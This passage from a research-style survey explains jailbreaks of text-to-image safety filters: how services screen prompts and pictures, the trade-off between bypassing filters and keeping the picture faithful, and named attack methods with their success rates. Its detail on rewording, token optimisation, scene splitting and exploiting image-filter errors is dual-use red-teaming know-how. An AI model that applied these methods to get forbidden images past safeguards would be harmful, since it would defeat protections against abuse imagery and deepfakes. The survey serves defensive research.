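# Jailbreak attacks on text-to-image safety filters: filter evasion against semantic fidelity

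## What do image services block, and what must a jailbreak achieve?

A text-to-image model is a program that turns a written description, the prompt, into a picture. Companies such as OpenAI and Google offer these models to the public through chat assistants and developer interfaces, and they forbid some kinds of picture. To enforce the ban, a service screens the prompt before generating anything, the finished picture before the user sees it, or both. A jailbreak is an attempt to get a forbidden picture despite the screening, most often by rewording the request. The reworded prompt may still be blocked, or it may pass every filter but produce a picture the attacker did not want. Researchers therefore measure both how often reworded prompts pass the filters (the bypass rate) and how closely the resulting pictures match the original request (semantic fidelity), and much of their work concerns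 the tension between the two.

Image services forbid broadly similar content. Google DeepMind's model card for its image generator, *Gemini 3.1 Flash Image* (2026), lists child sexual abuse material, hate speech, harassment, sexually explicit content, and dangerous content such as the promotion of suicide. The test categories in OpenAI's *ChatGPT Images 2.5 System Card* (September 2026) also include gore, extremism and political imagery, plus a catch-all category covering such things as religious figures and compromising fabrications about real people.

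The most serious of these categories are sexual images of children and intimate images of real people made without their consent. OpenAI warns that the greater realism of its 2.5 model could, without safeguards, make sexual deepfakes of real people more convincing. In November 2026, OpenAI's *Strengthening the fight against online child sexual abuse* announced a tool for detecting child sexual abuse material, and on the same day the company published a model card for an image classifier built for that purpose (OpenAI, 2026). Even rare failures matter because people now create 4 billion images a week with OpenAI's products, according to its *Introducing Images 2.6* (2026). If one image in a million were both forbidden and undetected (an illustration, not an estimate), those products alone would produce 4,000 such images a week.

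### One request, from prompt to picture

Suppose a service bans only pictures of dogs, and a user types "a brown dog asleep on a red sofa". A text filter first checks the prompt and either lets it through or refuses it with an error message. If the prompt passes, a text encoder splits it into tokens (words or pieces of words) and replaces each with a vector, a list of numbers that captures some of the token's meaning. The generator works from these vectors, not the words. It is commonly a diffusion model, which starts from random noise and removes the noise step by step, using the vectors to steer each step towards a picture that fits the description. An image filter then checks the picture and withholds or blurs it if it detects a dog. Otherwise, the user receives the picture unchanged.

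*JANUS* (Zheng, He and colleagues, 2026), a paper on jailbreaking such systems, describes essentially this arrangement, and most academic work assumes it. The text filter and the text encoder process the same text, but they are separate pieces of software, so one may interpret a phrase as "dog" when the other does not. Because of the random start, the same prompt gives a different picture on each run, so a prompt that works once may not work again.

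Commercial systems have since become more complicated than the textbook pipeline. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-4o System Card* (2025) describes an image generator embedded in the language model GPT-4o, which replaced the older, separate DALL·E 3. Google DeepMind also built Gemini 3.1 Flash Image on a general-purpose model, Gemini 3 Flash. A chat model that handles the conversation can refuse requests itself, in addition to any blocking by the filters. OpenAI (2025) measured the effect of these refusals on conversations that outside testers had written to break the system. The refusals raised the share of safe outcomes from 95.5% to 97.1%, but lowered the share of permissible requests that were not wrongly refused from 94.1% to 85.6%.

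By September 2026, OpenAI's image service ran at least three checks in sequence. According to OpenAI, a large language model first compares the request with the company's policies, before the request reaches the image generator. A second model, which the company calls a safety reasoning model, then examines all the text and any uploaded pictures that go into the generator, and later examines the finished picture. OpenAI had described these input and output checks in the same words for the previous version, Images 2.0. For requests to edit an uploaded picture, the company analyses the picture and instruction together, which is sensible because an innocent photograph and an innocent-sounding instruction can together produce a forbidden result.

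Animation complicates the last step. OpenAI's November 2026 release, Images 2.6, can produce short animations, and an animation can break the rules even if every frame is acceptable. Arab 48's *"تشات جي بي تي" يحصل على أدوات جديدة لإنشاء الصور المتحركة وتحريرها* (2026), an Arabic news report on the release and its system card, reports that OpenAI added controls for animations, some stricter than those for still images, and conceded that violations that arise from motion remain hard to detect.

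### The kinds of safeguard

The crudest text filter is a keyword list. The dog-banning service might refuse any prompt that contains "dog", "puppy" or "terrier". This check is fast and needs little compute, and anyone can see why it refused a prompt. But it also refuses prompts for a hot dog, and it misses any description of a dog that avoids the listed words.

A trained text classifier replaces the list with a statistical model. Its builders collect prompts, label each as acceptable or not, and train the model to score new prompts. The service refuses prompts that score above a chosen cut-off. Such a filter can catch wordings that nobody thought to list, if they resemble the training examples. Lowering the cut-off blocks more requests for dogs, but it also wrongly blocks more requests for hot dogs, an error called over-blocking.

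An LLM-based filter uses a large language model to check whether a prompt breaks the service's policy. Because the model responds to the meaning of the whole sentence, it can flag a description that makes the animal unmistakable without naming it. This check adds computing time to every request.

Filters on the finished picture follow a similar progression. An image classifier is trained on labelled pictures and gives each new one a score for, say, the presence of a dog. It doesn't use the prompt, so rewording the prompt helps an attacker get past it only if the picture also changes. A vision-language checker takes both pictures and text as input, so it can apply a written policy to a picture and take into account what the user asked for. It can also distinguish a dog from a dog-shaped cloud if the policy requires it. OpenAI describes its safety reasoning model, which is of this kind, as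 a multimodal model trained to reason about content policy and the intent of a prompt.

The remaining safeguard is to change the generator itself. Developers can fine-tune or edit a trained model so that it no longer produces a given concept, which researchers call concept erasure, or they can remove unwanted pictures from the data before training. Zheng and colleagues note that erasure may leave some of the unwanted ability in place and can spoil harmless pictures. They say commercial systems favour external filters because these are easy to attach and hardly affect the model's performance. A filter refuses a request, whereas a generator changed in either way still returns a picture but leaves out the suppressed concept. If that concept is dogs, an attacker who asks for a dog on a red sofa gets a picture of the sofa without the dog.

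How much of this the companies disclose varies a good deal.

| Safeguard | OpenAI, Images 2.5 | Google DeepMind, Gemini 3.1 Flash Image |
|---|---|---|
| Keyword list | No mention | No mention |
| Trained text classifier | Yes, in general terms | "Safety filtering", with no account of its type |
| LLM-based filter | Yes, before the request reaches the generator | As above |
| Image classifier | Yes, for uploaded pictures and as part of the wider system | As above |
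| Vision-language checker | Yes, on inputs and on the finished picture | As above |
| Measures inside the model | Filtering of training data; no mention of concept erasure | Filtering of training data, conditional pre-training, fine-tuning and reinforcement learning |

OpenAI says where each check is applied and roughly what sort of model performs it. Google DeepMind lists measures at every stage of training but describes everything that happens between the user and the model in a single phrase. Whether these documents mention a safeguard is only weak evidence of whether the company uses it, since a company might well run a keyword list and see no reason to advertise it. When Google's service refuses a prompt, an outside researcher can therefore seldom say which safeguard was responsible.

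Both companies also mark the images they generate. Google DeepMind embeds an invisible watermark, SynthID, in the output of the same model (whose consumer name is Nano Banana 2), and OpenAI uses SynthID together with a metadata standard, C2PA. These marks help people recognise an image as machine-made, but they don't block anything, so a jailbreak doesn't have to defeat them.

### The attacker's problem, stated formally

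Let *t* be the target prompt, the plain request that the service would refuse, and *p* an adversarial prompt, the reworded version. Write M(*p*) for the picture that the generator produces from *p*. Let T(*p*) equal 1 if the prompt passes the text filter and 0 if it does not, and let I(M(*p*)) do the same for the image filter. Finally, let *f* measure the similarity between a picture and a text. The attacker then wants to

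choose *p* to maximise *f*(M(*p*), *t*), subject to T(*p*) = 1 and I(M(*p*)) = 1.

If a service runs several checks on the prompt, as OpenAI does, T(*p*) equals 1 only if the prompt passes all of them. Most studies use the CLIP score as *f*, which compares the vectors that the CLIP model produces for a picture and a text.

The function *f* compares the picture with *t*, not with *p*. Suppose the attacker tries to avoid the text filter by asking for a brown cushion on a red sofa, and gets exactly that. The picture matches the prompt but is useless to the attacker, because the target prompt described a dog. The attacker could simply submit *t* if there were no filters, but must instead find a *p* that the filters treat differently from *t* and the generator treats much the same.

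Zheng and colleagues state the problem in another way. They ask for a prompt that meets three conditions:

1. Evasion: C(*p*, M(*p*)) = 1, where C is a single safety check that takes both the prompt and the picture into account.
2. Semantic similarity: *f*(M(*p*), *t*) ≥ τ₁.
3. Harmfulness: S(M(*p*)) ≥ τ₂, where S is an automatic scorer of how much forbidden content a picture contains.

The researchers fix the thresholds τ₁ and τ₂ in advance. Zheng and colleagues say the three conditions often compete with one another.

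The first statement maximises similarity, so a closer match is always better, whereas the second uses thresholds, so a picture that barely clears τ₁ counts as much as a perfect one. A study with a lenient τ₁ will therefore report more successes than one with a strict τ₁, even if the attacks are identical. But the second statement separates whether the picture contains forbidden content from whether it shows what the attacker asked for, which a single similarity score combines.

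The dog-banning service shows that an image can be harmful without being faithful to the attacker's target. The target is still the brown dog asleep on the red sofa, and three different adversarial prompts have passed every filter. The first produces a brown dog asleep on a red sofa. This image is harmful by the service's rules and faithful to the target, so the attack has succeeded on any definition. The second produces a black poodle running along a beach, which is harmful because it shows a dog but unfaithful because it isn't the picture the attacker wanted. The third produces a red sofa with a brown blanket on it, which passed the image filter because it contains nothing the service bans.

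Neither threshold alone would sort these cases correctly. S depends only on the picture, so the poodle would pass. The blanket might pass a similarity threshold, since the sofa, the colours and the composition all match the target prompt and only the dog is missing. When a sentence has one forbidden element and several innocent ones, the innocent ones can account for much of the similarity score.

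A successful attack must produce a picture that the scorer S (or a human judge) classifies as forbidden but the service's own image filter does not. If the filter were identical to S, with the same cut-off, no picture could meet both conditions, and every attack would fail by definition. Reported successes may therefore include pictures that the filter wrongly passed and pictures that the researchers' scorer wrongly flagged.

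Developers' own figures show how common the harmless outcome can be. OpenAI tested the complete Images 2.5 system on prompts written to draw out forbidden pictures. For Sunburst, one of the system's two versions, 77.0% of the prompts ended in a safe picture, the safeguards blocked 21.9%, and 1.09% produced a forbidden picture that would have reached the user. For sexual content, only 10.4% ended in a safe picture and 89.1% were blocked. For Images 2.6, Arab 48 reports unblocked shares of 1.72% and 2.14% for the two versions, on 3,077 difficult prompts. OpenAI's categories cover only harmfulness, so the poodle on the beach would count as a failure of the safeguards, just as the dog on the sofa would. This is the right way to count for a company that has promised to show no dogs.

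Whether fidelity matters to anyone but the attacker depends on the content. A sexual image of a child is abuse material whether or not it matches the prompt. An intimate image meant to show a real person does much less harm to that person if they are unrecognisable in it.

### What the attacker can see

The difficulty of a jailbreak depends on what the attacker knows about T, I and M. In a white-box setting, the attacker has the model's weights and can compute how a small change in the prompt would alter the result. This is realistic for generators whose developers publish the weights, such as Stable Diffusion. But someone who runs a generator on their own computer can usually switch off an external filter, so white-box attacks on such filters have limited practical value. White-box attacks are more useful for testing concept erasure, which cannot be switched off, and for preparing prompts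 to use on other systems.

A black-box attacker has only the access an ordinary customer has. Zheng and colleagues assume an attacker who has no access to parameters or gradients and receives either a picture or a rejection message, but may use outside tools, such as a freely available scorer of sexual content, to evaluate the results. A rejection message need not reveal which filter caused it. It also comes with no picture, so the attacker can learn about fidelity to the target only from prompts that pass.

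In a transfer attack, an attacker develops prompts against one system, often an open model on a private computer, and then submits them to another. This requires few queries to the target, perhaps only one per prompt. But the target may have different filters and a different text encoder, so it may refuse a prompt that produced a dog on the first system, or accept it and produce an unrelated image, such as a sofa.

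The number of queries matters because a service can observe its customers over time, whereas the formal statement treats each prompt as a separate attempt. OpenAI says that it monitors use in real time and afterwards, and that in its programme against biological misuse it has suspended accounts that show a continuing pattern. An attacker who needs hundreds of refused prompts to find one that works may lose the account first.

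## Why does getting past the filter tend to change the picture?

The text filter and the generator both work from the prompt, so an attacker who rewords a blocked request changes the input to both. The words that trigger the filter are usually the words that determine what the generator draws. In "a brown dog asleep on a red sofa", "dog" triggers the dog-banning service's filter and is also the only word that specifies a dog. If the attacker deletes it, the prompt passes, but it now describes only something brown on a red sofa, and the generator may well draw a cushion.

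Gentler changes have a similar effect. A vaguer word for the animal gives the filter weaker evidence and the generator a weaker instruction. This argument assumes that both programs get the idea of a dog from the same features of the text, and the severity of the trade-off depends on how far that is true.

### A worked example

Suppose the service's text filter gives every prompt a risk score between 0 and 1, and an attacker has four rewordings. All the numbers in the table are invented. The fidelity figures are modelled on CLIP scores, where even a good match gets only about 0.3. In *Dynamic Optimization and Safety Indicator Injection for Jailbreaking Text-to-Image Models*, Chen, Lin and colleagues (2026) measured an average of 0.288 when they gave plain target prompts to an unfiltered generator.

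| Rewording | Prompt | Filter risk | Fidelity |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | a brown hound asleep on a red sofa | 0.95 | 0.29 |
| B | a brown pet with floppy ears asleep on a red sofa | 0.60 | 0.27 |
| C | a brown pet asleep on a red sofa | 0.40 | 0.25 |
| D | something brown and soft on a red sofa | 0.15 | 0.21 |

If the service blocks every prompt with a risk above 0.5, C and D pass, and the attacker's best fidelity is 0.25. If it blocks everything above 0.3, only D passes, and the best fidelity is 0.21. Compared with an unfiltered service, the stricter cut-off lowers the best fidelity by 0.08, which in this example means the image shows a cushion instead of a dog.

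Let F(*c*) be the highest fidelity among the rewordings whose risk is at most *c*. Lowering *c* can only remove rewordings, so F(*c*) either falls or stays the same. In this weak sense every filter creates a trade-off, and how steeply fidelity falls depends on which rewordings exist.

Adding a rewording E, with a risk of 0.20 and a fidelity of 0.28, nearly removes the conflict, although the filter and the generator are unchanged. E passes at both cut-offs, so the best available fidelity is 0.28 in either case, only 0.01 lower than without the filter. The conflict returns if the service lowers the cut-off below 0.20, because E then fails and the attacker has to use D again. But a cut-off that low would also block many harmless prompts.

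An attacker who never finds E sees only the steep trade-off among A to D, and may conclude that the filter is better than it is. Any trade-off researchers measure therefore depends on how well the attacker searched, as well as on the filter and the generator.

### Passing and fidelity as overlapping sets

Wen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Jailbreaking Text-to-Image Models Through Cracks*, describe the problem geometrically. Each filter *k* has a pass region B*ₖ*, the set of prompts it accepts. Another set, F, contains the prompts whose pictures are similar enough to the picture that the target prompt would produce. A successful prompt must lie in the overlap of all these sets:

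E\* = B₁ ∩ B₂ ∩ … ∩ B*_K* ∩ F.

The chance that a randomly drawn prompt lands in E\* is at most the chance that it lands in the smallest of the sets. Adding another filter either lowers this limit or leaves it unchanged.

The trade-off between passing the filter and fidelity is a negative association between the two, which the limit alone doesn't produce. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that half of all rewordings pass the filter and a tenth are faithful. At most a tenth can both pass and be faithful, and a twentieth would if passing were unrelated to fidelity. The actual share should be lower than a twentieth, because faithful rewordings are the most likely to fail, as argued at the start of this section.

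Wen and colleagues go further and claim that the chance of success tends towards the product of the separate chances, which would shrink exponentially as a service adds filters. This would follow if the filters erred independently, but Wen and colleagues do not show that they do. Two filters trained on similar examples may accept mostly the same prompts, so the second would add little protection. Even if very few prompts pass every filter, the service may not be protected, because attackers search for prompts that work rather than drawing them at random.

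A change that gets a prompt past one filter can also leave it exposed to another. According to Wen and colleagues, garbled wording may defeat a keyword list but be flagged as unnatural by a more sophisticated check, while a fluent paraphrase looks natural but keeps the meaning that an LLM-based filter detects. Since a rejection may not reveal which filter caused it, the attacker's next revision may fix the wrong problem or lose fidelity for no gain.

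### How the filter and the generator differ

Rewording E is possible because the filter and the generator are different models, trained for different purposes. Nothing in their training forces them to agree on which phrases mean "dog", so E might use a phrase the generator has learned to associate with dogs but that was missing from the filter's training examples. Li, Wang and Wang (2026), in *Mind the Gap*, call this mismatch the filter-generator discrepancy. The two models typically split text into tokens differently and encode those tokens with different networks, and may differ in how much they take sentence structure into account.

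The paper's definition has two parts. Let A_F(*p*, *c*) be how recognisable a concept *c* is to the filter in prompt *p*, and A_G(*p*, *c*) how recognisable it is to the generator. A change from the target prompt *t* to *p* exploits the discrepancy only if

A_F(*p*, *c*) ≪ A_F(*t*, *c*) and A_G(*p*, *c*) ≈ A_G(*t*, *c*).

A rewording must make the filter much less able to detect the concept, while the generator retains it about as well as before. Rewording A fails the first condition because the filter still detects the dog easily, D fails the second because the dog is gone, and E meets both.

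An outsider can't observe either quantity, so Li and colleagues estimated them with public stand-ins for the filter and the generator's text encoder. They kept only changes that lowered the stand-in filter's risk estimate while preserving the encoded meaning, then searched for good combinations of them. They did not query the target system while building a prompt.

The test of the attack used 150 prompts on six systems, each pairing one of two text filters with one of three openly available generators. None had an image filter. With four pictures allowed per prompt, the attack produced at least one forbidden picture for an average of 29.2% of prompts as measured by one automatic detector, and 33.3% as measured by another. The strongest earlier attack in the test scored about 8 percentage points lower on the first detector and 12 lower on the second.

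In a more direct test of the cause, the researchers removed the screening for discrepancy and left the search unchanged. The average bypass rate fell from 62.3% to 52.3%, and the average CLIP score fell from 0.278 to 0.270. The screening had therefore improved both evasion and fidelity, as one would expect if it steered the search towards rewordings like E. If passing the filter always reduced fidelity, the screening should have lowered the CLIP score. The gain in fidelity is small, though, and comes from a single set of 150 prompts.

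Evading the filter still conflicted with preserving the prompt's meaning. In a pilot study, Li and colleagues made the search aim for a lower risk and got prompts they describe as "safe but semantically hollow", which passed the filter but no longer produced the intended content. The same thing happens to the attacker in the worked example who goes from C to D. The bypass rate also depended on the filter, at 75.3% for a small trained classifier and 49.3% for an LLM-based filter. Li and colleagues attribute this to the LLM-based filter's ability to interpret whole sentences, which leaves fewer changes that the filter misses but the generator does not. When they built prompts with just one type of stand-in filter, the prompts worked well against that type and poorly against the other. This means a prompt exploits a gap between the generator and a particular kind of filter.

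Li and colleagues directly tested only one half of the definition, whether their changes reduced the filter's recognition of a concept. They did not test the generator's side in isolation because, they explain, no score computed from text alone can capture what survives the text encoder and the many denoising steps. They relied on the final pictures instead, and counted a success whenever a detector flagged one as forbidden, even if it didn't show what the target prompt described.

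*MacPrompt* (2026), a paper on another attack, supplies some of the missing evidence by comparing pictures. The text of its adversarial prompts was more similar to harmless prompts than to the original prompts, but the pictures they produced clustered tightly with those from the originals. The paper also tested bans on everyday objects, including cats, cars and dogs.

### Twenty prompts followed step by step

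Chen and colleagues recorded what happens to a prompt during an attack. Their method, OptJail, uses a language model to rewrite the prompt repeatedly, with the text filter's response and the CLIP score of the resulting picture as feedback. For this analysis, they picked 20 prompts by hand from a set of 200 and ran the attack on each for up to 50 steps. The filter was ShieldLM, a 7-billion-parameter safety model, and the generator was FLUX.1-schnell.

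At each step they recorded how safe the filter judged the prompt to be. ShieldLM gives its verdict as a word, and before doing so it assigns a score ℓ to each candidate word. The researchers converted the scores for "safe" and "unsafe" into a probability:

P(safe) = exp(ℓ_safe) / (exp(ℓ_safe) + exp(ℓ_unsafe)).

They also measured the similarity between the current prompt and the target prompt using encodings from CLIP and T5, a text encoder that FLUX uses. Both measures compare prompts, so they measure the picture's fidelity only indirectly.

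In the first few steps, P(safe) rose past the filter's threshold and both similarities dropped. In later steps, the similarities returned to high values while P(safe) stayed high. In terms of the worked example, the attack first moved from A towards D, then reached something like E.

The researchers then mapped how the prompts had moved within each model's internal representation. In ShieldLM, the prompts moved from the region of unsafe prompts to the region of safe ones. In the T5 encoding, they shifted during the attack but ended close to where they started. Chen and colleagues conclude that the attack mainly changes how the filter represents the prompt and leaves the meaning the generator uses largely intact.

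This is the most detailed evidence for the discrepancy, but part of the pattern follows from the experiment's design. OptJail accepts a prompt only after its picture reaches a set CLIP score, so every successful run ends with acceptable fidelity. The design does not guarantee that prompts exist that both pass the filter and reach that score, or that the language model can find them. On the full set of 200 prompts, 99.0% of the rewritten versions passed ShieldLM, which suggests that such prompts are common for this filter.

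The contrast between the two maps is also less clear than it looks. The researchers took ShieldLM's representation at the point where the model is about to give its verdict, so it would almost have to change when the verdict changed. They averaged the T5 encoding over the whole prompt, and changing a few words in a long prompt shifts that average only slightly. They drew both maps with t-SNE, which shows which items are neighbours but can distort the distances between groups.

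*Seeing It Before It Happens* (2025), a paper on detecting forbidden pictures while the generator is still producing them, reports a different pattern. Plain and adversarial prompts formed clearly separate groups in the text encoder's output and overlapped strongly only later, in the noise that the generator predicted for removal. This suggests that an adversarial prompt's text encoding can differ a good deal from a plain prompt's and still lead to much the same picture. Different attacks and text encoders may explain the disagreement with Chen and colleagues, and t-SNE maps can exaggerate how far apart two groups are. The papers disagree about where inside the generator the difference between the prompts disappears, but both support the conclusion that a generator can produce similar pictures from prompts that a text filter treats quite differently.

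Chen and colleagues also tested partial versions of OptJail, adding one component at a time. They used the vision-language model InternVL2-2B as the image filter.

| Version of the attack | Passed text filter | Passed image filter | CLIP score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repeated rewriting, no feedback | 47.0% | 62.5% | 0.2457 |
| + feedback from the text filter | 91.5% | 66.5% | 0.2557 |
| + feedback from the CLIP score | 88.0% | 56.5% | 0.2760 |
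| + examples of failed attempts | 99.0% | 59.0% | 0.2762 |
| + a component aimed at the image filter | 99.0% | 75.5% | 0.2715 |

Feedback from the CLIP score raised fidelity but lowered the text bypass rate by 3.5 percentage points, which is the usual trade-off. Adding the next component raised the text bypass rate to 99.0% with no loss of fidelity. The filter and generator had not changed, so the earlier drop must have come from the limits of the search. The CLIP scores average only over successful prompts, so the rows cover slightly different sets of prompts. The older attacks that Chen and colleagues compared with OptJail mostly did well on one measure and badly on the other, and some of that may also be due to weak search.

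### Why an image filter is a harder case

In the same experiment, the share of pictures that passed the image filter fell from 66.5% to 56.5% when the pictures became more faithful. The component that lifted the text bypass rate to 99.0% brought the image filter's pass rate back up to only 59.0%. A separate component, which changes the picture to mislead the image filter, raised it to 75.5% but lowered the CLIP score from 0.2762 to 0.2715. Wen and colleagues describe the same conflict, in which a rewording that weakens the cues in the text may strengthen the forbidden content in the picture and so make the picture easier for an image filter to reject.

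This is because a text filter has to predict what the generator will draw, whereas an image filter checks the result. Suppose the dog-banning service had a perfect image filter, which blocked a picture if and only if it showed a dog. Every picture faithful to "a brown dog asleep on a red sofa" shows a dog, so the filter would block them all, however the attacker worded the prompt, and the attacker could at best get a picture of the sofa without the dog.

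A faithful picture gets past an image filter only when the filter makes an error. If the filter misses a share *q* of the faithful pictures that an attacker's prompts produce, at most a share *q* of them can get through, however well the prompts evade the text filter. An attacker can run the same prompt again, and if the errors were independent, the chance that at least one of *n* faithful pictures gets through would be 1 − (1 − *q*)ⁿ. With a hypothetical miss rate of 2%, fifty pictures would give a chance of about 64%. Real errors are unlikely to be independent, because pictures from the same prompt resemble one another, and a service that monitors its users may notice repeated blocked attempts.

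The kind of error a filter makes depends on its design. *Mirage* (2026), a paper on attacking image filters, distinguishes three common designs. Some filters use CLIP to compare the whole picture with a list of forbidden concepts. Others classify the picture directly as safe or unsafe. Region-level detectors look for specific forbidden things within the picture. A small dog in a large room may barely affect a whole-picture comparison, while a region-level detector finds it easily. Each design draws the boundary between safe and unsafe in a different place, so one filter may catch a picture that another misses.

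A text filter can't be perfect in the same way, because it would have to predict what the generator will draw, and the prompt doesn't fully determine that. "A pet asleep on a red sofa" might produce a dog on one run and a cat on the next. If only one of these were banned, no single decision on the prompt would be right for both pictures.

Filters also face a theoretical limit. *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* (Ball, Gluch and colleagues, 2025) proves that, for some language models, no prompt filter that runs much faster than the model can tell adversarial prompts from innocent ones. The proof hides the harmful instruction in a time-lock puzzle, a cryptographic problem that takes a known amount of computation to solve, so the model can solve it but the faster filter can't. The result relies on standard cryptographic assumptions and on a model built for the purpose,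 which the researchers acknowledge behaves in a contrived way. It doesn't show that any existing image generator has this weakness, but it does mean that a text filter much faster than its model can't come with a general guarantee, because some models can extract meanings from a prompt that the filter cannot compute in time.

Ball and colleagues prove a similar result for filters on a model's output, but only for cases where harm is hard to judge. They note that an output filter is trivial to build when harm is easy to judge. Dogs are easy to recognise, so an image filter for dogs could in principle come close to perfect. A compromising fake picture of a real person is harder to judge, because whether it is false depends on facts outside the picture.

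### When the conflict is unavoidable

The attacker cannot escape the trade-off if the filter and the generator rank prompts in the same order. Suppose the filter's risk score always rises with how strongly a prompt makes the generator draw a dog. A cut-off on risk then also limits how strongly any prompt that passes can do so, and a better search cannot raise that limit. A perfect image filter has the same effect more directly, because it checks the image itself. If the filter and the generator rank some prompts differently, the attacker may find one that strongly makes the generator draw a dog but scores below the filter's cut-off.

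For small changes to a prompt there is a precise version of this. Wen and colleagues represent prompts as points in a continuous space and calculate how a step that lowers one filter's score affects another filter's score. The same calculation works for a filter's risk *r* and the fidelity *s*. A small step of size ε in the direction −∇*r*, the direction in which risk falls fastest, changes fidelity by about −ε⟨∇*r*, ∇*s*⟩. If risk and fidelity tend to rise together, the inner product is positive and the step loses fidelity. But the attacker can remove the part of the step that affects fidelity and move in the direction

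*d* = −∇*r* + (⟨∇*r*, ∇*s*⟩ / ‖∇*s*‖²) ∇*s*.

To a first approximation, a small step along *d* lowers the risk without changing fidelity, unless ∇*r* and ∇*s* point in exactly the same direction, in which case every small reduction in risk also reduces fidelity. However, the calculation overstates what an attacker can do, because real prompts consist of words and there may be no phrase at the point that *d* leads to.

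By this standard, the conflict with today's text filters looks largely avoidable. OptJail got almost every prompt past ShieldLM with CLIP scores close to those of unfiltered target prompts, and Li and colleagues improved bypass and fidelity together, though from a much lower level of success. The conflict with image filters is closer to unavoidable, because the filter checks for the very content the attacker wants, so the attacker can only exploit the filter's mistakes. Li and colleagues suggest bringing the filter's and generator's representations closer together. Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) base the defence in *Disciplined Diffusion* on the observation that adversarial prompts often stay close to their harmful originals in CLIP's encoding. If such defences work, rewordings like E will become rarer, and attackers will be left with choices like those between A and D.

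## What kinds of attack exist, and what does each give up?

Every attack searches for rewordings like E in the worked example, which the filters accept and the generator still draws as a dog. *RunawayEvil* (2025), a paper on attacking image-to-video models, divides attacks into those that search over tokens and those that have a language model write the prompt. *Jailbreak Attacks and Defenses against Multimodal Generative Models* (Liu, Cui and colleagues, 2024) sorts them by how much of the system the attacker can reach. The six families below draw on both schemes and are listed roughly in the order they appeared, though their dates overlap and some methods fit more than one family.

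### Replacing words or tokens

Researchers wrote the first attacks by hand. In *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses on Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (2024), a survey of work up to June 2024, Zhang, Hu and colleagues trace these attacks to two papers from 2022. Raphaël Millière got forbidden pictures from DALL·E 2 with invented words made from parts of words in several languages. Javier Rando and colleagues found that Stable Diffusion's image filter mainly targeted sexual content and ignored gore, and that adding unrelated detail to a prompt could get even sexual pictures past it. Writing prompts by hand was slow and unreliable. When other researchers later tried the examples from Rando's paper, about a third got past Stable Diffusion's filter, which they were written for, and none got past DALL·E 2's.

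That later test comes from *SneakyPrompt* (Yang, Hui and colleagues, 2023), which automated the search to measure how robust existing filters were. It counted a prompt as adversarial only if it passed the filter and its picture resembled the one the target prompt would have produced. SneakyPrompt keeps most of the prompt and replaces the sensitive words with made-up ones. It uses reinforcement learning, in which a program improves its choices by trial and reward, and rewards both passing the filter and matching the target. The attacker needs an ordinary customer's access and a public text encoder.

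SneakyPrompt succeeded 96.4% of the time on average against six filters attached to Stable Diffusion, using about 15 queries per prompt. It beat an image classifier that blocked cats and dogs 99.4% of the time, and it needed only about two queries to defeat a keyword list. The hardest of the six was a trained text classifier, where it succeeded 78.8% of the time and needed about 20 queries. Its success rate was lower against DALL·E 2's own undisclosed filter, at 57.2%.

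The researchers also compared the filters' scores before and after the attack, where a score above 0.5 counts as forbidden. The average scores for the five filters ranged from 0.546 to 1.000 before the attack and from 0.000 to 0.482 after it. The similarity between picture and target prompt was 0.298 without a filter and between 0.267 and 0.291 under attack, with the lowest value against the trained text classifier. This was early evidence that filter scores could drop a long way with little loss of fidelity. However, the search normally stopped only once similarity had reached a set minimum, so average similarity could not have fallen much further. For four of the five filters, the new scores were also just below the cut-off, so a slightly stricter filter would presumably have blocked many of the prompts.

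SneakyPrompt is weak at evasion because its made-up words are easy to spot. Yang, Hui and colleagues, who developed it, proposed a filter for words not found in any dictionary and noted that no existing service used one.

### Optimising strings with access to the model

A second family uses the numbers inside the model. If the attacker has the text encoder *E*, the usual aim is to

choose *p* to maximise cos(*E*(*p*), *E*(*t*)),

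so that the generator receives nearly the same instruction from *p* as from the target prompt *t*. MMA-Diffusion does this with gradients, which show how each small change would affect the similarity, and excludes sensitive words. Ring-A-Bell uses the encoder's output without gradients and improves its prompts by a genetic algorithm, which repeatedly varies and recombines the best candidates. Other methods use the whole generator. P4D, for example, attacks models that have undergone concept erasure by matching the noise they predict to that predicted by an unrestricted model.

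Zhang, Hu and colleagues rank the possible objectives by difficulty. Matching text encodings is the easiest, matching noise predictions is harder, and optimising a classifier's output on the finished picture is the hardest. Definitions of "grey-box" access vary. Liu and colleagues use the term for an attacker who has only the encoder, whereas Wei, Yuan and colleagues (2025), in *Responsible Diffusion*, use it for someone who can extract the generator's intermediate output at each denoising step.

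These attacks use computing time on the attacker's own machine instead of queries to the service. They give up evasion, since the objective above doesn't make the result read like language. Zhang, Hu and colleagues point out that attacks on concept erasure can ignore text filters because the systems they target have none. Success against an erased model is therefore weak evidence that an attack would work on a service that also checks prompts. An attacker can use these strings against commercial generators only by transfer.

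### Splitting a scene into separate descriptions

The Divide-and-Conquer Attack (DACA), which appeared in late 2023, uses a language model to describe the elements of a forbidden picture separately, in harmless terms, and then combine the descriptions into one prompt. DACA needs no feedback to write this prompt. A later method, Chain-of-Jailbreak, spreads the request over several turns as a series of innocent-looking edits, each made to the picture returned at the previous turn. Both attacks work with a customer's access.

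Splitting puts fidelity at risk because the generator has to reassemble the parts. Asked for brown fur, a wet nose, four paws and a wagging tail on a red sofa, it may draw a cat, or a cushion with paws. The survey by Zhang, Hu and colleagues reports that Stable Diffusion has trouble placing several objects in one picture and attaching each property to the right object. Splitting doesn't guarantee evasion either, since a filter that checks the whole prompt processes all the parts together. In *Dynamic Defense Profiling Enables Cognitive Jailbreak of Text-to-Image Models*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tried DACA on 95 prompts for sexual content. Their percentages work out to 14 successes against a keyword list and one against a trained text classifier.

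### Rewriting by a language model

From 2024, a growing group of attacks used a language model to rewrite the request in fluent prose. Perception-Guided Jailbreak (PGJ) replaces the forbidden element with something that looks similar but means something else. *Reason2Attack* (2025) reports that PGJ sends the service a single query. Reason2Attack instead trains a language model to reason about how to reword a prompt. Another method, MJA, uses metaphor.

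Rewriting the prompt takes few queries but tends to lose fidelity. If the attacker asks the dog-banning service for "a small tame wolf asleep on a red sofa", the prompt may pass, but the generator may draw a wolf. A method that submits only one prompt cannot correct this. UPAM addresses the problem by training its own rewriting model in two stages, first to get past the defences and then to bring the picture back towards the target.

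Training of this kind shifts work to before the attack, and skipping it can weaken the attack. *AutoPrompt* (2025) describes a language model trained to add readable endings to prompts. Without the training, the endings were less readable, contained more banned words and worked less well.

### Search by language-model agents

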